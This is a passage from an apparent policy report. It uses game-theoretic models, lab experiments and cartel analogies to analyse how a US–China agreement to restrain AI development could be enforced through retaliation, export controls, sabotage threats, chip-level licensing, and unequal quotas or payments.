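The two models differ in the risk a state faces when it advances alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the more capable player, so a state that cheats alone creates the full danger and is exposed to it. In Gan's baseline, a state that cheats alone runs a modest risk, which doubles if the other state responds by racing.

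The table applies Gan's formulas to four combinations of risk. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 in all of them.

| Risk if one state advances | Risk if both race | Breakout | Mutual racing | Waiting while the rival advances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | Cheating is tempting, but the threat to race is believable |
| 20% | 80% | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | Cheating is tempting and the threat is not believable |
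| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | Cheating does not pay, but each state races if it expects the other to |
| 80% | 80% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Restraint is better whatever the rival does |

The second row shows the problem Gan describes, and the last row shows Fudenberg and Koh's result. A race carries the same 80% risk in both rows, but they differ in whether advancing alone is ruinous for the state that does it.

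Gan's simulation suggests that whether the threat to resume racing is believable depends on who cheats. A leader that develops at full speed with no rival runs a 75% risk, compared with 80% in a race. Cheating at that level of risk would be worth only 0.45, so a leader that believed these numbers would not want to cheat. Gan attributes 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk in a race to the leader's programme and only 13 to the follower's, which is still well short of the most dangerous capabilities when the race ends. A follower can therefore cheat at much less risk than the leader would create by racing in response, which makes the leader's threat less believable.

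If the main fear is losing control of a very capable system, Fudenberg and Koh's assumption looks closer to the truth for states near the frontier. A secret project would have fewer outside checks than an open one, and a breakout is meant to be fast. But a government considering one might well believe that its own scientists would be careful and its rival's would not. It would then place itself in the second row, even if the last row described the real risks.

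### Forgiving a breach

Even a credible threat to resume racing is open to renegotiation, because once both states are racing, both would gain by overlooking the breach and returning to restraint. A state that foresees this is less deterred from cheating.

Farrell and Maskin proposed a test for whether an agreement can withstand renegotiation. An agreement fails if it ever prescribes behaviour that all parties would prefer to replace with other behaviour it prescribes. A grim trigger fails because permanent racing is worse for both states than the restraint they started with. Gan's game excludes renegotiation and assumes that a state that starts cheating continues until the game ends.

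The threat to resume racing deters a breach unless forgiveness is very likely. A state with a δ of 0.76 is deterred if it thinks there is a 15% chance that racing would continue for good, even if both states would otherwise return to restraint the following year. A state that is certain of forgiveness gains 0.7 from every breach and loses nothing.

One solution is a punishment that benefits the victim. After a breach, the cheat holds back for a year while the victim races, and then both return to restraint. The victim gets 3.2 in that year, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. The cheat gets only 0.6, but refusing and racing would only postpone the punishment. With Gan's payoffs, the cheat accepts if its δ is at least 0.21. The threat of this punishment deters a breach if δ is at least 0.37, which is slightly above the 0.32 required by a grim trigger and below the 0.47 required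 by a one-year race.

For AI, this would mean that a state that cheated would have to idle some of its chips while its rival trained models above the agreed limit. It would have to trust that one year would not give the rival a decisive lead, which would be hard just after the agreement had broken down. A smaller penance is easier to imagine. The cheating state might give up a tenth of its permitted compute for a year and let its rival use that amount, while inspectors check both.

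### False alarms and limited retaliation

Harsh punishments also do more harm when inspectors make mistakes. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) gives the standard analysis, using cartels. Firms agree to limit their output, but each sees only the market price. A low price may mean that a firm has overproduced, or just that demand was weak. The firms therefore compete for a fixed time whenever the price falls below an agreed trigger, then limit their output again. In equilibrium no firm cheats, but weak demand still sets off price wars. The firms have to fight them even though they know nobody cheated, because otherwise cheating would be profitable.

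In an AI agreement, innocent events could look like cheating, as weak demand can in a cartel. Chips could go missing from an inventory, or a data centre's power use could jump in a way that looks like training. Suppose that inspectors catch half of real breaches, and in 10% of years report a breach that never happened. Under a grim trigger, two honest states would have a 35% chance of keeping their agreement for ten years.

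The table compares three punishments under these assumptions, using Gan's payoffs for two states with a δ of 0.76. It also assumes that a year of undetected cheating gives the cheater the breakout payoff once, but not a permanent victory.

| Response to a reported breach | Does it deter cheating? | Average yearly payoff if both comply |
|---|---|---|
| Race for one year | No | 2.39 |
| Race for two years | Yes, narrowly | 2.32 |
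| Race for ever | Yes | 2.14 |

The best punishment is the shortest one that still deters breaches, and better inspection allows a shorter one. If inspectors caught 80% of breaches and raised a false alarm in only 2% of years, one year of racing would be enough to deter them, and honest states would average 2.48.

The comparison with cartels has a serious weakness, though. Firms can go back to their old prices when a price war ends. Two years of racing would leave both states with much stronger models, perhaps well beyond what anyone knew how to make safe, and agreeing to stop again would not return them to where they had been.

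Retaliation in proportion to the breach avoids some of this. If one state trained a model at twice the permitted size, the other would train one such model too. A government is more likely to carry out this threat because it would give up little by doing so and the rest of the agreement would stay in force. But if a state expects inspectors to miss half of all breaches, a response that only cancels the gain from cheating is too weak to deter it. The penalty has to be at least twice the gain.

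Proportionate retaliation can also prolong a conflict that began by mistake. If A retaliates for a breach that B never committed, B sees a real breach by A and retaliates in turn, and each then has a new grievance. The two states could lower this risk by requiring an inspection of the suspected site before any response, though that uses up part of the response window. They could also agree in advance which responses do not count as new breaches.

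### Withholding chips and trade

Penalties that don't involve racing don't add to the risk of catastrophe, so even a government that is terrified of AI could impose them. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Once a deal existed, Washington could use the same threat to protect it, most obviously by threatening to cut China's access to chips.

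That would hurt China far more than the United States. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that chips rented in other countries supply two-fifths of China's AI compute. The November export rule caps these rentals and requires licences for chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Chinese technology shares in Hong Kong fell 13% in two weeks, led by Alibaba, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*. Noahpinion's *America's chip export controls are working* reports an IFP estimate that if no chips reached China through exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China.

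The United States could also make its models harder to learn from. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not follow closely behind American ones. Chinese laboratories follow partly through distillation and partly by using methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. Cutting off this help could matter more than cutting off chips. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which knowledge spreads to the follower adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. Either would give the leader more time to respond to a breach. But much of the spread is hard to stop because researchers share ideas through published work and conversation.

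Trade penalties also hurt the country that imposes them, and Washington has already backed down once to avoid that harm. Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war was so effective that Trump gave way, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, attributes the softer American line on technology to fear of China's export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. GZERO Media thinks Washington designed even the November rule to avoid antagonising Beijing too much. A Chinese leader could therefore reasonably doubt that the next American penalty would last.

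China's control over rare earth supplies would give it a way to punish an American breach without racing. An American cutoff of chips would mainly hurt Chinese technology companies, whereas a Chinese cutoff of rare earths would hurt American manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI. Those manufacturers would press Washington to settle, which makes the Chinese threat more effective, but the threat also gives them a reason to find other suppliers beforehand.

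Critics argue that chip controls help China learn to do without American chips. Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* concludes that past restrictions failed to slow Chinese science and technology, and reports that some analysts think they sped it up. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) claims that China does not want the chips on offer, which is hard to believe given the scale of smuggling. A column in the Hindustan Times, *The Jensen Huang Panic*, cites a Reuters report that tougher controls on chips and distillation were visibly slowing Chinese progress within weeks.

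*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that U.S. chip controls made AI development in China costlier and less certain, and that Chinese developers adapted by using weaker chips that the rules allowed and models that needed less compute. A sudden chip cut-off would probably hurt a state's AI development for a year or two, until its developers adapted. That might be long enough to answer a breach of an agreement, but it would make the next threat weaker.

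A penalty also requires having something left to withhold. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes an American choice between making technology deals with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and compute, and predicts something in between. Strict enforcement now would leave Washington with little to withhold after a breach. Selling chips under licence would preserve the threat, but would give China compute it could use to cheat. China would also have to believe that the chips would keep coming as long as it complied.

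Without a believable threat to resume racing, trade penalties would have to be very large to deter a breakout. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, a penalty must be at least 1.4 on Gan's scale to cancel the 0.7 a state gains from a breakout. Control of the technology is worth 4 on the same scale, and a state that had won it might not care about sanctions. Trade penalties are better suited to minor breaches, such as undeclared chips, where the gain is small and racing would be out of proportion.

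### Threatening to disable a rival's projects

A state could also try to stop a breach from succeeding. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state signals that it would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI. It might start by covertly corrupting a training run, move on to cyberattacks on power or cooling, and finally bomb data centres. States that expect this have little reason to make the attempt.

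The threat to attack a rival's AI project helps the weaker state most, because wrecking a project takes much less compute than matching it. If China expected to lose a race, its threat to resume racing might not be believable, but it could still threaten to attack. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a hypothetical case of this kind. An American company, working with its government, builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China threatens war unless development slows down. The two countries then sign a mostly one-sided agreement in which China monitors American development, possibly in exchange for access to older American models or a share of the economic gains.

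A state that sabotaged a rival's data centres would reveal how it had got into the rival's systems and could expect an attack on its own data centres in return. The United States would have more to lose, since most of the world's AI compute is on its territory. Sabotage also destroys machines more easily than knowledge, so a state that kept its algorithms and model weights could start again wherever it had chips. An attack might therefore delay the rival by months without resolving the dispute.

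The main objection is that an attack could start a war between nuclear powers. That risk may make a threat to attack even less believable than the threat to race, especially when the evidence is unclear. A government would have to decide how much progress was worth bombing a rival over. If it set the threshold too low, a false alarm could start a war, and if it set it too high, the rival could get very close to a decisive lead.

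The threat of sabotage also makes inspection harder. A state that fears attack has good reason to bury or disperse its data centres and to keep inspectors from learning where the power and cooling systems are weakest. Plan A deals with this by placing each side's new data centres within the other's reach. That would make the threat easier to carry out, but both governments would have to accept the vulnerability before either has cheated.

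### Building the limit into the chips

Hardware could enforce a limit without anyone having to decide on a punishment. The chips Aarne and Petrie propose would block forbidden computations, so a state would not have to choose between racing and waiting when another tried to break the limit. Renegotiation would also matter less, because there would be no punishment that hurt both sides and that both wanted to cancel.

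A weaker version would require each chip to have a current licence to run at full speed, with both governments signing every renewal. If one side broke the agreement, the other could refuse to sign, and the cheat's chips would slow down when their licences ran out. With monthly licences, that would take at most about a month. The penalty would do the punisher little harm and would be easy to reverse after a false alarm.

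Most of the burden comes before any breach. The states would have to design the mechanism, test it against attackers with a government's resources, and put it into millions of chips. Replacing or modifying existing hardware would cost the United States far more than China, because it has far more chips. China would probably take on the greater security risk, since it would depend on controls inside chips that American companies had designed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, including the possibility of remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that the chip had any such feature, but an agreed mechanism would include one by design.

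Washington would have the same worry about a mechanism made by Huawei. The licensing scheme would also let either government withhold a signature because of a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, even if nobody had broken the AI agreement. Slowing the chips instead of stopping them would limit the damage to hospitals and businesses, but would leave a state that cheated with some of its compute.

The mechanism also could not control chips that lacked it. A state could keep a hidden stock of older chips and use them for a breakout while following every rule at its declared data centres. If the other state discovered this, it could stop signing licences for the declared chips, but it would still need a way to respond to the hidden project.

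## How unequal costs cap the depth of cuts

The deeper an agreement cuts, the more a state can gain by breaking it, but the harm its rival can do in return is limited. Beyond some depth, the gain exceeds that harm. This depth differs between states with different costs, so if both must make the same cut, the state with the lower threshold determines how deep the cut can be.

### Why good compliance can mean little restraint

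In the early 1990s several scholars of international law observed that states keep most of their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes those that don't. They blamed most violations on vague wording, weak administration or unexpected economic change, and concluded that treaties need good management more than penalties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) that this overlooks how states choose their treaties. Governments avoid signing what they expect to break, so high compliance may only show that their treaties required little.

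Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. In the earlier example of a ceiling of 2 on training runs, the follower had planned a run of exactly 2, so it would comply fully without giving anything up.

In the paper's tariff example, two countries would each charge 100% without a deal, and both have a discount factor of 0.95. A country gains so little by cheating on a 5% cut that two periods of retaliation are enough to deter it. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the value of the deal, so retaliation has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than 37.19%.

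The history of arms control partly fits this argument. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers at roughly the existing level. Its successor, SALT II, would have let the two countries' nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70%. Trade agreements are a better test because their rules became stricter over time. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization, which replaced it in 1995 and required deeper commitments, authorises retaliation unless all members object.

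The treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder to explain. One eliminated a class of missiles and another cut strategic warheads by about 40%, yet neither had enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues suspect that these treaties were shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that would have kept the weapons was disappearing. This explanation is more convincing for the 1991 warhead cuts than for the 1987 missile treaty, because few people in 1987 expected the Soviet Union to collapse.

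Downs and colleagues also accept that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement has. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect. If it made both governments more afraid of racing, each would be less tempted to cheat, and the same threat of punishment could support deeper cuts.

### The limit on an equal cut

A small model illustrates what happens when two states must make the same cut at different costs. The model is original to this report, and its numbers are invented.

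Each year, state i cuts its AI development by eᵢ below the racing level. It gains vᵢ for each unit that its rival, j, cuts, because the shared danger falls and the competition eases. Its own cut costs it (cᵢ/2)eᵢ². The square reflects the assumption that a state gives up its least useful projects first, so each further unit costs more than the last. The state's yearly payoff is

vᵢeⱼ − (cᵢ/2)eᵢ²

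and both states get 0 if they race. A state's own restraint also makes it safer, but a state acting alone would already have made any cut that was worthwhile for this reason. The model counts only cuts beyond that point.

Suppose both states adopt a grim trigger. A state that cheats avoids the cost of its own cut for one year while still benefiting from its rival's cut, and from then on both race. Complying is at least as good if

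[vᵢeⱼ − (cᵢ/2)eᵢ²]/(1 − δ) ≥ vᵢeⱼ.

This rearranges to

eᵢ² ≤ kᵢeⱼ, where kᵢ = 2δvᵢ/cᵢ.

If both states make the same cut, e, the condition becomes e ≤ kᵢ. It has to hold for both, so the deepest equal cut they can sustain is the smaller of the two values of k.

Let v be 1 and δ be 0.4 for both states, and let their costs be 1.6 and 0.4. Then k is 0.5 for the high-cost state and 2 for the low-cost state. Equal cuts can be at most 0.5 each, although the low-cost state would comply with a cut four times as deep. If both costs were 1.0, the limit would be 0.8 each. The average cost is the same in both cases, so the inequality alone reduces the possible cut by more than a third.

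| Equal cut | What the high-cost state saves by cheating for a year | Yearly value of the agreement to the high-cost state | Smallest δ at which the high-cost state complies | Smallest δ at which the low-cost state complies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

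Doubling the cut from 0.25 to 0.50 quadruples what the high-cost state saves by cheating but raises the agreement's value to that state by only 50%. At a cut of 1.25, the agreement is worth no more to that state than racing, so the threat of racing can't keep it in. The deepest cut each state will keep to is its own break-even depth multiplied by δ.

An equal cut of 1.0 would bring the two states the largest combined gain, but they can sustain a cut of only 0.5. The shallower cut still gives them three-quarters of that gain, because costs are lowest for the first units of restraint. A treaty requiring 0.7 would be worse than one requiring 0.5, because the high-cost state would do better to cheat and both states would end up racing without restraint.

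The high-cost state's cost sets the limit, so lowering it from 1.6 to 1.2 would raise the limit to 0.67, while lowering the low-cost state's cost would not help. Negotiators could lower the high-cost state's cost by changing what the agreement restricts. The United States would probably have the higher cost if the agreement shut down existing chips, and China might have it under a long freeze. Unequal quotas or payments could also make use of the low-cost state's willingness to cut further.

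### Low fear, impatience and inspection costs

A state might also refuse deep cuts because it gains little from its rival's cuts or because it is impatient. A state with the low cost of 0.4 still has a k of 0.5 if it gains only 0.25, instead of 1, from each unit its rival cuts. Its government might think that racing is fairly safe or that its rival's programme hardly matters. An impatient state with a cost of 1.0 and a v of 1 has a k of 0.5 if its δ is 0.25, which might be the case under a leader who expects to lose office soon.

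It is therefore hard to tell from a government's refusal why it refused. Deeper cuts would be possible in any of these cases if restraint required governments to give up less. Convincing evidence of danger might also persuade a government that sees none to agree to deeper cuts, but it might not persuade an impatient leader.

The leader could give up more by restraining itself and gain less from the follower's restraint. In Gan's simulated race, most of the danger comes from the leader's programme, so the follower's restraint improves the leader's safety much less than the leader's restraint improves the follower's. But a US government that feared China was about to overtake it would also value Chinese restraint for protecting its lead.

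Slow detection lowers the limit for both states. If a breach went unanswered for two years instead of one, δ² would replace δ in the formula for k. The high-cost state's limit would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and the low-cost state's from 2 to 0.8.

Inspection adds a cost that need not shrink when the cut does, since inspectors may see the same secrets whether they are checking a deep cut or a shallow one. Suppose hosting them costs each state F a year, and a state that cheats still has to host them in the year it does so. The condition for an equal cut becomes

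δ(vᵢe − F) ≥ (cᵢ/2)e².

With F at 0.1, the high-cost state complies only if the cut is between about 0.14 and 0.36. A deeper cut is too tempting to break, and a shallower one brings too little benefit to offset the exposure. If F is above 0.125, no equal cut works. A modest first agreement would therefore need limited inspections, because with the access that a deep agreement requires, it could fail even if neither state found the cut itself hard to accept.

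### When one state expects to win the race

In Gan's agreement game, both states either pause completely or advance, so the depth of cuts is fixed. Unequal costs therefore change how long the pause can last rather than how deep it is.

Gan's main example assumes that each state would win half the control over the technology in a race. A pause preserves these shares. If the leader would instead win 60%, the follower can expect only 40% whether the two race or pause, but a successful breakout would still give it full control. The follower would then gain more by cheating and lose less if caught.

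The table shows how the leader's share affects the follower's choice, before monitoring costs, and how long cooperation lasts.

| Leader's share of control in a race | Follower's gain from an undetected breach | Follower's loss if caught in time | Response window needed (months) | Last month at which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.52 | 1.56 | 5.39 | 25.7 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 1.50 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
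| 55% | 0.88 | 1.44 | 8.94 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 1.06 | 1.38 | 11.15 | 2.9 |

Raising the leader's expected share from 50% to 60% shortens the agreement by 16 months. Under the same formulas, no agreement could start if the leader expected more than about 62%. Halving the cost of monitoring would let agreements last much longer, until about month 25 when the leader expected 60%.

In the table, the agreement lasts longest when the leader's share is 45%, even though the leader then gains less from cooperation than the follower. Gan fixes the leader's response window at 12 months, so deterring the leader does not get harder as compute grows. The follower's window does shrink, and a larger share makes the follower less tempted to use it. If the two states had equal windows, equal shares would be best.

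One state can therefore be reluctant because of money and another because of its position. A deep cut in compute would cost the United States more in idle chips and lost sales, but China might be more tempted to cheat on a complete pause, because the pause would keep it behind. The United States has about seven times as much compute, so its leaders could easily expect to win more than 62% of the control. But the two countries' models are close in capability, which makes a more even contest look possible, and an agreement depends on what each government believes.

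### When the leader would hold back alone

A large lead can make the leader more willing to stop and the follower less willing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* analyzes a contest with one final winner and describes four outcomes, or "strategic worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, each holds back only if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

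Which outcome occurs depends on how bad a disaster would be, D, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1. A state has one threshold for holding back when its rival does, given earlier, and another for holding back even when its rival races:

D ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] × (eᴮ − 1) × L − 1.

L is the state's own chance of losing when both states make the same choice. In the table, as before, a racing winner's AI is safe with probability 0.9 (s = 0.9), losing is worse than winning by 1 (W = 1), and racing alone doubles a state's odds of winning (eᴮ = 2).

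| Leader's chance of losing if both make the same choice | Both race | Each holds back only if the other does | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | D below 1.5 | D from 1.5 to 3.5 | Never | D above 3.5 |
| 40% | D below 2.0 | D from 2.0 to 2.6 | Never | D above 2.6 |
| 20% | D below 0.8 | Never | D from 0.8 to 3.0 | D above 3.0 |

In the last row, if a disaster is twice as bad as victory is good, the follower races and the leader pauses. When both hold back, the follower wins 20% of the time. Racing alone raises this to 33%. A disaster then happens only if the follower wins and its AI proves unsafe, a chance of about 3%, which the follower thinks is worth taking. The leader still wins two times in three without racing, and racing too would add much more danger than it removed. The states choose differently only because of their positions in the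 race, since both think a disaster would be equally bad.

Threatening to resume racing would not help the leader here. The leader prefers to pause even when the follower races, so the follower has no reason to believe the threat. The leader would need a different penalty, such as withholding chips. It could also let the loser keep part of the value of victory. If that share were 30%, the follower would hold back once D reached 1.8 instead of 3.0.

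Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence also favours restraint, because it makes a sprint less likely to decide who wins. Under the default assumption that a winner who races has a 15% chance of losing control, once D reaches about 1.6, each of two evenly matched states would hold back if the other did. Doubling the paper's measure of technological uncertainty lowers that threshold to about 0.8.

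The model covers a single decision, under the assumptions that both states consider a disaster equally bad and that the first to build superintelligence ends the contest. A follower that could catch up after losing would have less reason to gamble. The United States may also not be the cautious leader in the third outcome, since its president has asked American companies not to slow down.

### Experiments with unequal players

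Laboratory experiments can test whether the player with less reason to cooperate sets the limit. Bland, Bochet and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation Under the Shadow of Inequality*, had 770 university students in the United States and Spain play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for money. A player who defected on a cooperating partner earned 10 points and the partner earned nothing. If both defected, each earned 3. The researchers varied the chance of another round (δ) and what the players earned when both cooperated. Each student played ten repeated games with changing partners.

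| Points when both cooperate | Smallest δ at which a grim trigger works | First-round cooperation at δ = 0.1 | First-round cooperation at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 each | 0.14 | 40% | 70% |
| 9 for one and 6 for the other | 0.57 | 12% | 32% |
| 6 each | 0.57 | 11% | 34% |
| 9 and 6, with the players swapping roles every round | 0.44 | Not tried | 50% |

The unequal pairs, in which one player's reward was 9 and the other's was 6, cooperated about as often as pairs in which both earned 6, as expected if the less willing player sets the limit. In the later games at a δ of 0.8, an estimated 43% of the better-paid players in unequal pairs used an always-defect strategy, compared with 12% of players in pairs where both earned 9. Both groups had the same payoffs, so the better-paid players in unequal pairs probably defected more because they expected less cooperation from their partners.

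Inequality itself seemed to matter little. Bland and colleagues used separate games to measure how much each student disliked earning less than someone else, and that dislike did not predict who would cooperate. Taking turns in the better-paid role did raise cooperation, as expected if people respond to their own long-run earnings.

An earlier and much smaller experiment suggests the opposite. In Beckenkamp, Hennig-Schmidt and Maier-Rigaud's *Cooperation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2007), 54 students in Bonn played 40 rounds, each with the same partner throughout. In the high-payoff game, a player earned 12 if both cooperated, 18 by defecting on a cooperator and 6 if both defected. The low payoffs were two-thirds of these. In the unequal game, one player had the high payoffs and the other had the low ones.

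Students cooperated 70% of the time when both had low payoffs, 59% when both had high payoffs and 39% when the payoffs were unequal. Only one of nine unequal pairs kept up mutual cooperation for more than 20 rounds, compared with 11 of 18 equal pairs. The lower-paid players usually ended it. They defected right after mutual cooperation nine times, compared with twice for the better-paid players.

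Each player's ratio of temptation to reward was the same in all three games, so the grim-trigger formula predicts no difference between the games. Beckenkamp and colleagues suggest that unequal players also have to agree on what a fair outcome would be. The players could have equalised their earnings at an average of 9 points a round if the better-paid player had always cooperated and the other had defected every fourth round, but no pair found this pattern. One pair alternated defections for the last 20 rounds, averaging 9 and 6 points, whereas steady cooperation would have given them 12 and 8.

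The larger study is the better guide to the effect of incentives because its games had no known last round and it had 110 students in each condition, compared with nine pairs in the Bonn experiment. The Bonn result still suggests a plausible extra problem, since governments often care about doing better than a rival. A Chinese leader might reject a deal that was better for China than racing if it visibly confirmed American superiority. Unlike the Bonn students, though, negotiators can discuss a complicated compromise. In older experiments that Beckenkamp and colleagues review, pairs who could exchange messages often found patterns of play that made up for unequal payoffs.

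None of these students could fall behind, because every round offered the same choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* studied a race in which players could. Its 338 participants, recruited online, started level. Each safe choice moved a player forward one step, while each unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. A player who had made only unsafe choices and won the prize faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group.

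The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers had planned to test whether a higher risk of a setback, or a participant's general attitude to risk, changed behaviour. Neither had a clear effect, and they found the link with race position only when they explored the data afterwards. Among players who had just seen both sides choose safety, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 without them). For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival, being ahead was estimated to raise those odds slightly.

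The rival's last move predicted a player's choice more reliably. If a player was level with the rival and had just chosen safety, the odds of switching to unsafe development rose by 80% to 90% after the rival chose it. This suggests that one state's breach could quickly lead to another's, whether or not the second state was behind. But the players risked only their own earnings, so the experiment did not test how people behave when their recklessness endangers both sides.

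### Unequal firms in cartels

Cartels offer evidence from decisions with more money at stake. Economists generally think that cost differences make a cartel harder to sustain. A firm with low production costs earns more on every extra unit it sells and would do better than the others in a price war, so it has more to gain from cheating and less to fear from retaliation.

A producer with low production costs thus gives up more by holding back. The AI equivalent would be a state whose laboratories get more capability out of each chip. That state gives up more when chips stand idle, and it expects to do well if the agreement collapses. By this analogy, the leader is more likely to cheat, whereas in Gan's example with unequal shares, the follower is more likely to.

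Jeanine Miklós-Thal qualifies the usual view in *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry*. If firms with equal costs could sustain a cartel, firms with unequal costs can sustain at least some restraint, because they can agree on punishments severe enough to hurt even the most efficient firm. The most profitable cartel is still harder to maintain with unequal costs. Similarly, in the two-state model, unequal costs reduce the equal cut from 0.8 to 0.5 but not to zero, although that model allows no punishment harsher than racing.

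Real cartels also cope with more inequality than the simplest theory suggests. Davies and Olczak's *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* distinguishes firms that openly negotiate a cartel from firms that merely learn to avoid competing. The European Commission's merger cases and laboratory experiments both suggest that unspoken cooperation works mainly between two firms of similar size. By contrast, prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very different sizes, according to the paper.

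A negotiated AI agreement would have more in common with those cartels, because governments could discuss quotas, exchange information and settle complaints. They could also use inspectors openly, whereas a cartel has to hide from the law. But prosecuted cartels are an unusual sample, because they lasted long enough to attract attention and left enough evidence for a case. The sample also excludes firms whose differences prevented any agreement.

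## Unequal quotas and payments

Under equal cuts, the low-cost state cuts much less than it would be willing to. In the two-state example, with costs of 1.6 and 0.4 and a δ of 0.4, the largest equal cut both states would keep to is 0.5, but the low-cost state would keep to a cut four times as large. The agreement could set the low-cost state a tighter quota (a smaller permitted amount of compute or training), or the high-cost state could pay it to cut further.

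### Unequal cuts without payment

A state in this example complies as long as the square of its own cut is no more than k times its rival's cut, where k is 0.5 for the high-cost state and 2 for the low-cost state. A deeper cut by one state gives the other more to lose, so the other will keep to a deeper cut too. The two limits meet when the high-cost state cuts by 0.794 and the low-cost state by 1.26:

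- High-cost state: 0.794² = 0.63, and 0.5 × 1.26 = 0.63
- Low-cost state: 1.26² = 1.59, and 2 × 0.794 = 1.59

The unequal quotas yield a joint gain over racing of 1.23 a year, compared with 0.75 for equal cuts. Most of the improvement goes to the high-cost state, whose yearly gain rises from 0.30 to 0.76. The low-cost state more than doubles its cut but gains only 0.03 a year more than it would under equal cuts.

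If the two states could trust each other completely, they would choose different cuts. The joint gain is largest when each state cuts until one more unit would cost it as much as that unit is worth to its rival. Those cuts are 0.625 for the high-cost state and 2.5 for the low-cost state, and they produce a joint gain of 1.56. But the low-cost state would bear a cost of 1.25 for a benefit of 0.625, so it would do better to race, however patient it was.

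### Payment after compliance

Suppose instead that the high-cost state cuts by 0.5 and the low-cost state by 2.0. The high-cost state pays the low-cost state 0.6 at the end of each year, once inspectors have confirmed that the low-cost state complied.

The high-cost state gains 2.0 a year from its rival's cut, loses 0.2 from its own and pays 0.6, which leaves 1.2. With a δ of 0.4, that is worth 1.2/(1 − 0.4) = 2.0 over the life of the agreement. If it cheated, it would get 2.0 for one year, pay nothing, and then race. The two totals are equal, so it is just willing to comply. If it made the cut but refused to pay, it would get only 1.8.

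The low-cost state gains 0.5 from its rival's cut and 0.6 from the payment, and bears a cost of 0.8. This leaves it with 0.3 a year, or 0.5 over the life of the agreement. If it cheated, it would get 0.5 for one year and no payment, so it too is only just willing to comply.

If the high-cost state paid at the start of the year, the low-cost state could take the 0.6, skip its cut and still benefit from its rival's restraint. It would then get 1.1, more than twice what it gets by complying.

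Payments help because they let one state's interest in the agreement cover the other's costs. Let the cuts be e_H and e_L, for the high-cost and low-cost states, and let the payment be t. The two conditions for compliance are

δe_L ≥ 0.8e_H² + t

δe_H + t ≥ 0.2e_L²

Adding them removes t:

δ(e_H + e_L) ≥ 0.8e_H² + 0.2e_L².

Without payments, each state's stake in the agreement's future has to cover the cost of its own cut, but with payments, only their combined stakes have to cover their combined costs. When the high-cost state cuts by 0.5 and the low-cost state by 2.0, the high-cost state has a stake of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2, leaving 0.6 to spare. The low-cost state has a stake of 0.2 and a cost of 0.8, so it is 0.6 short.

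For the jointly ideal cuts, the combined condition is 3.125δ ≥ 1.5625, so δ must be at least 0.5. When δ is exactly 0.5, the payment must be 0.94.

| Arrangement | High-cost state's cut | Low-cost state's cut | Yearly payment | High-cost state's gain | Low-cost state's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts, no payment | 0.50 | 0.50 | None | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Equal cuts with payment | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.19 to the high-cost state | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
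| Unequal cuts, no payment | 0.79 | 1.26 | None | 0.76 | 0.48 | 1.23 |
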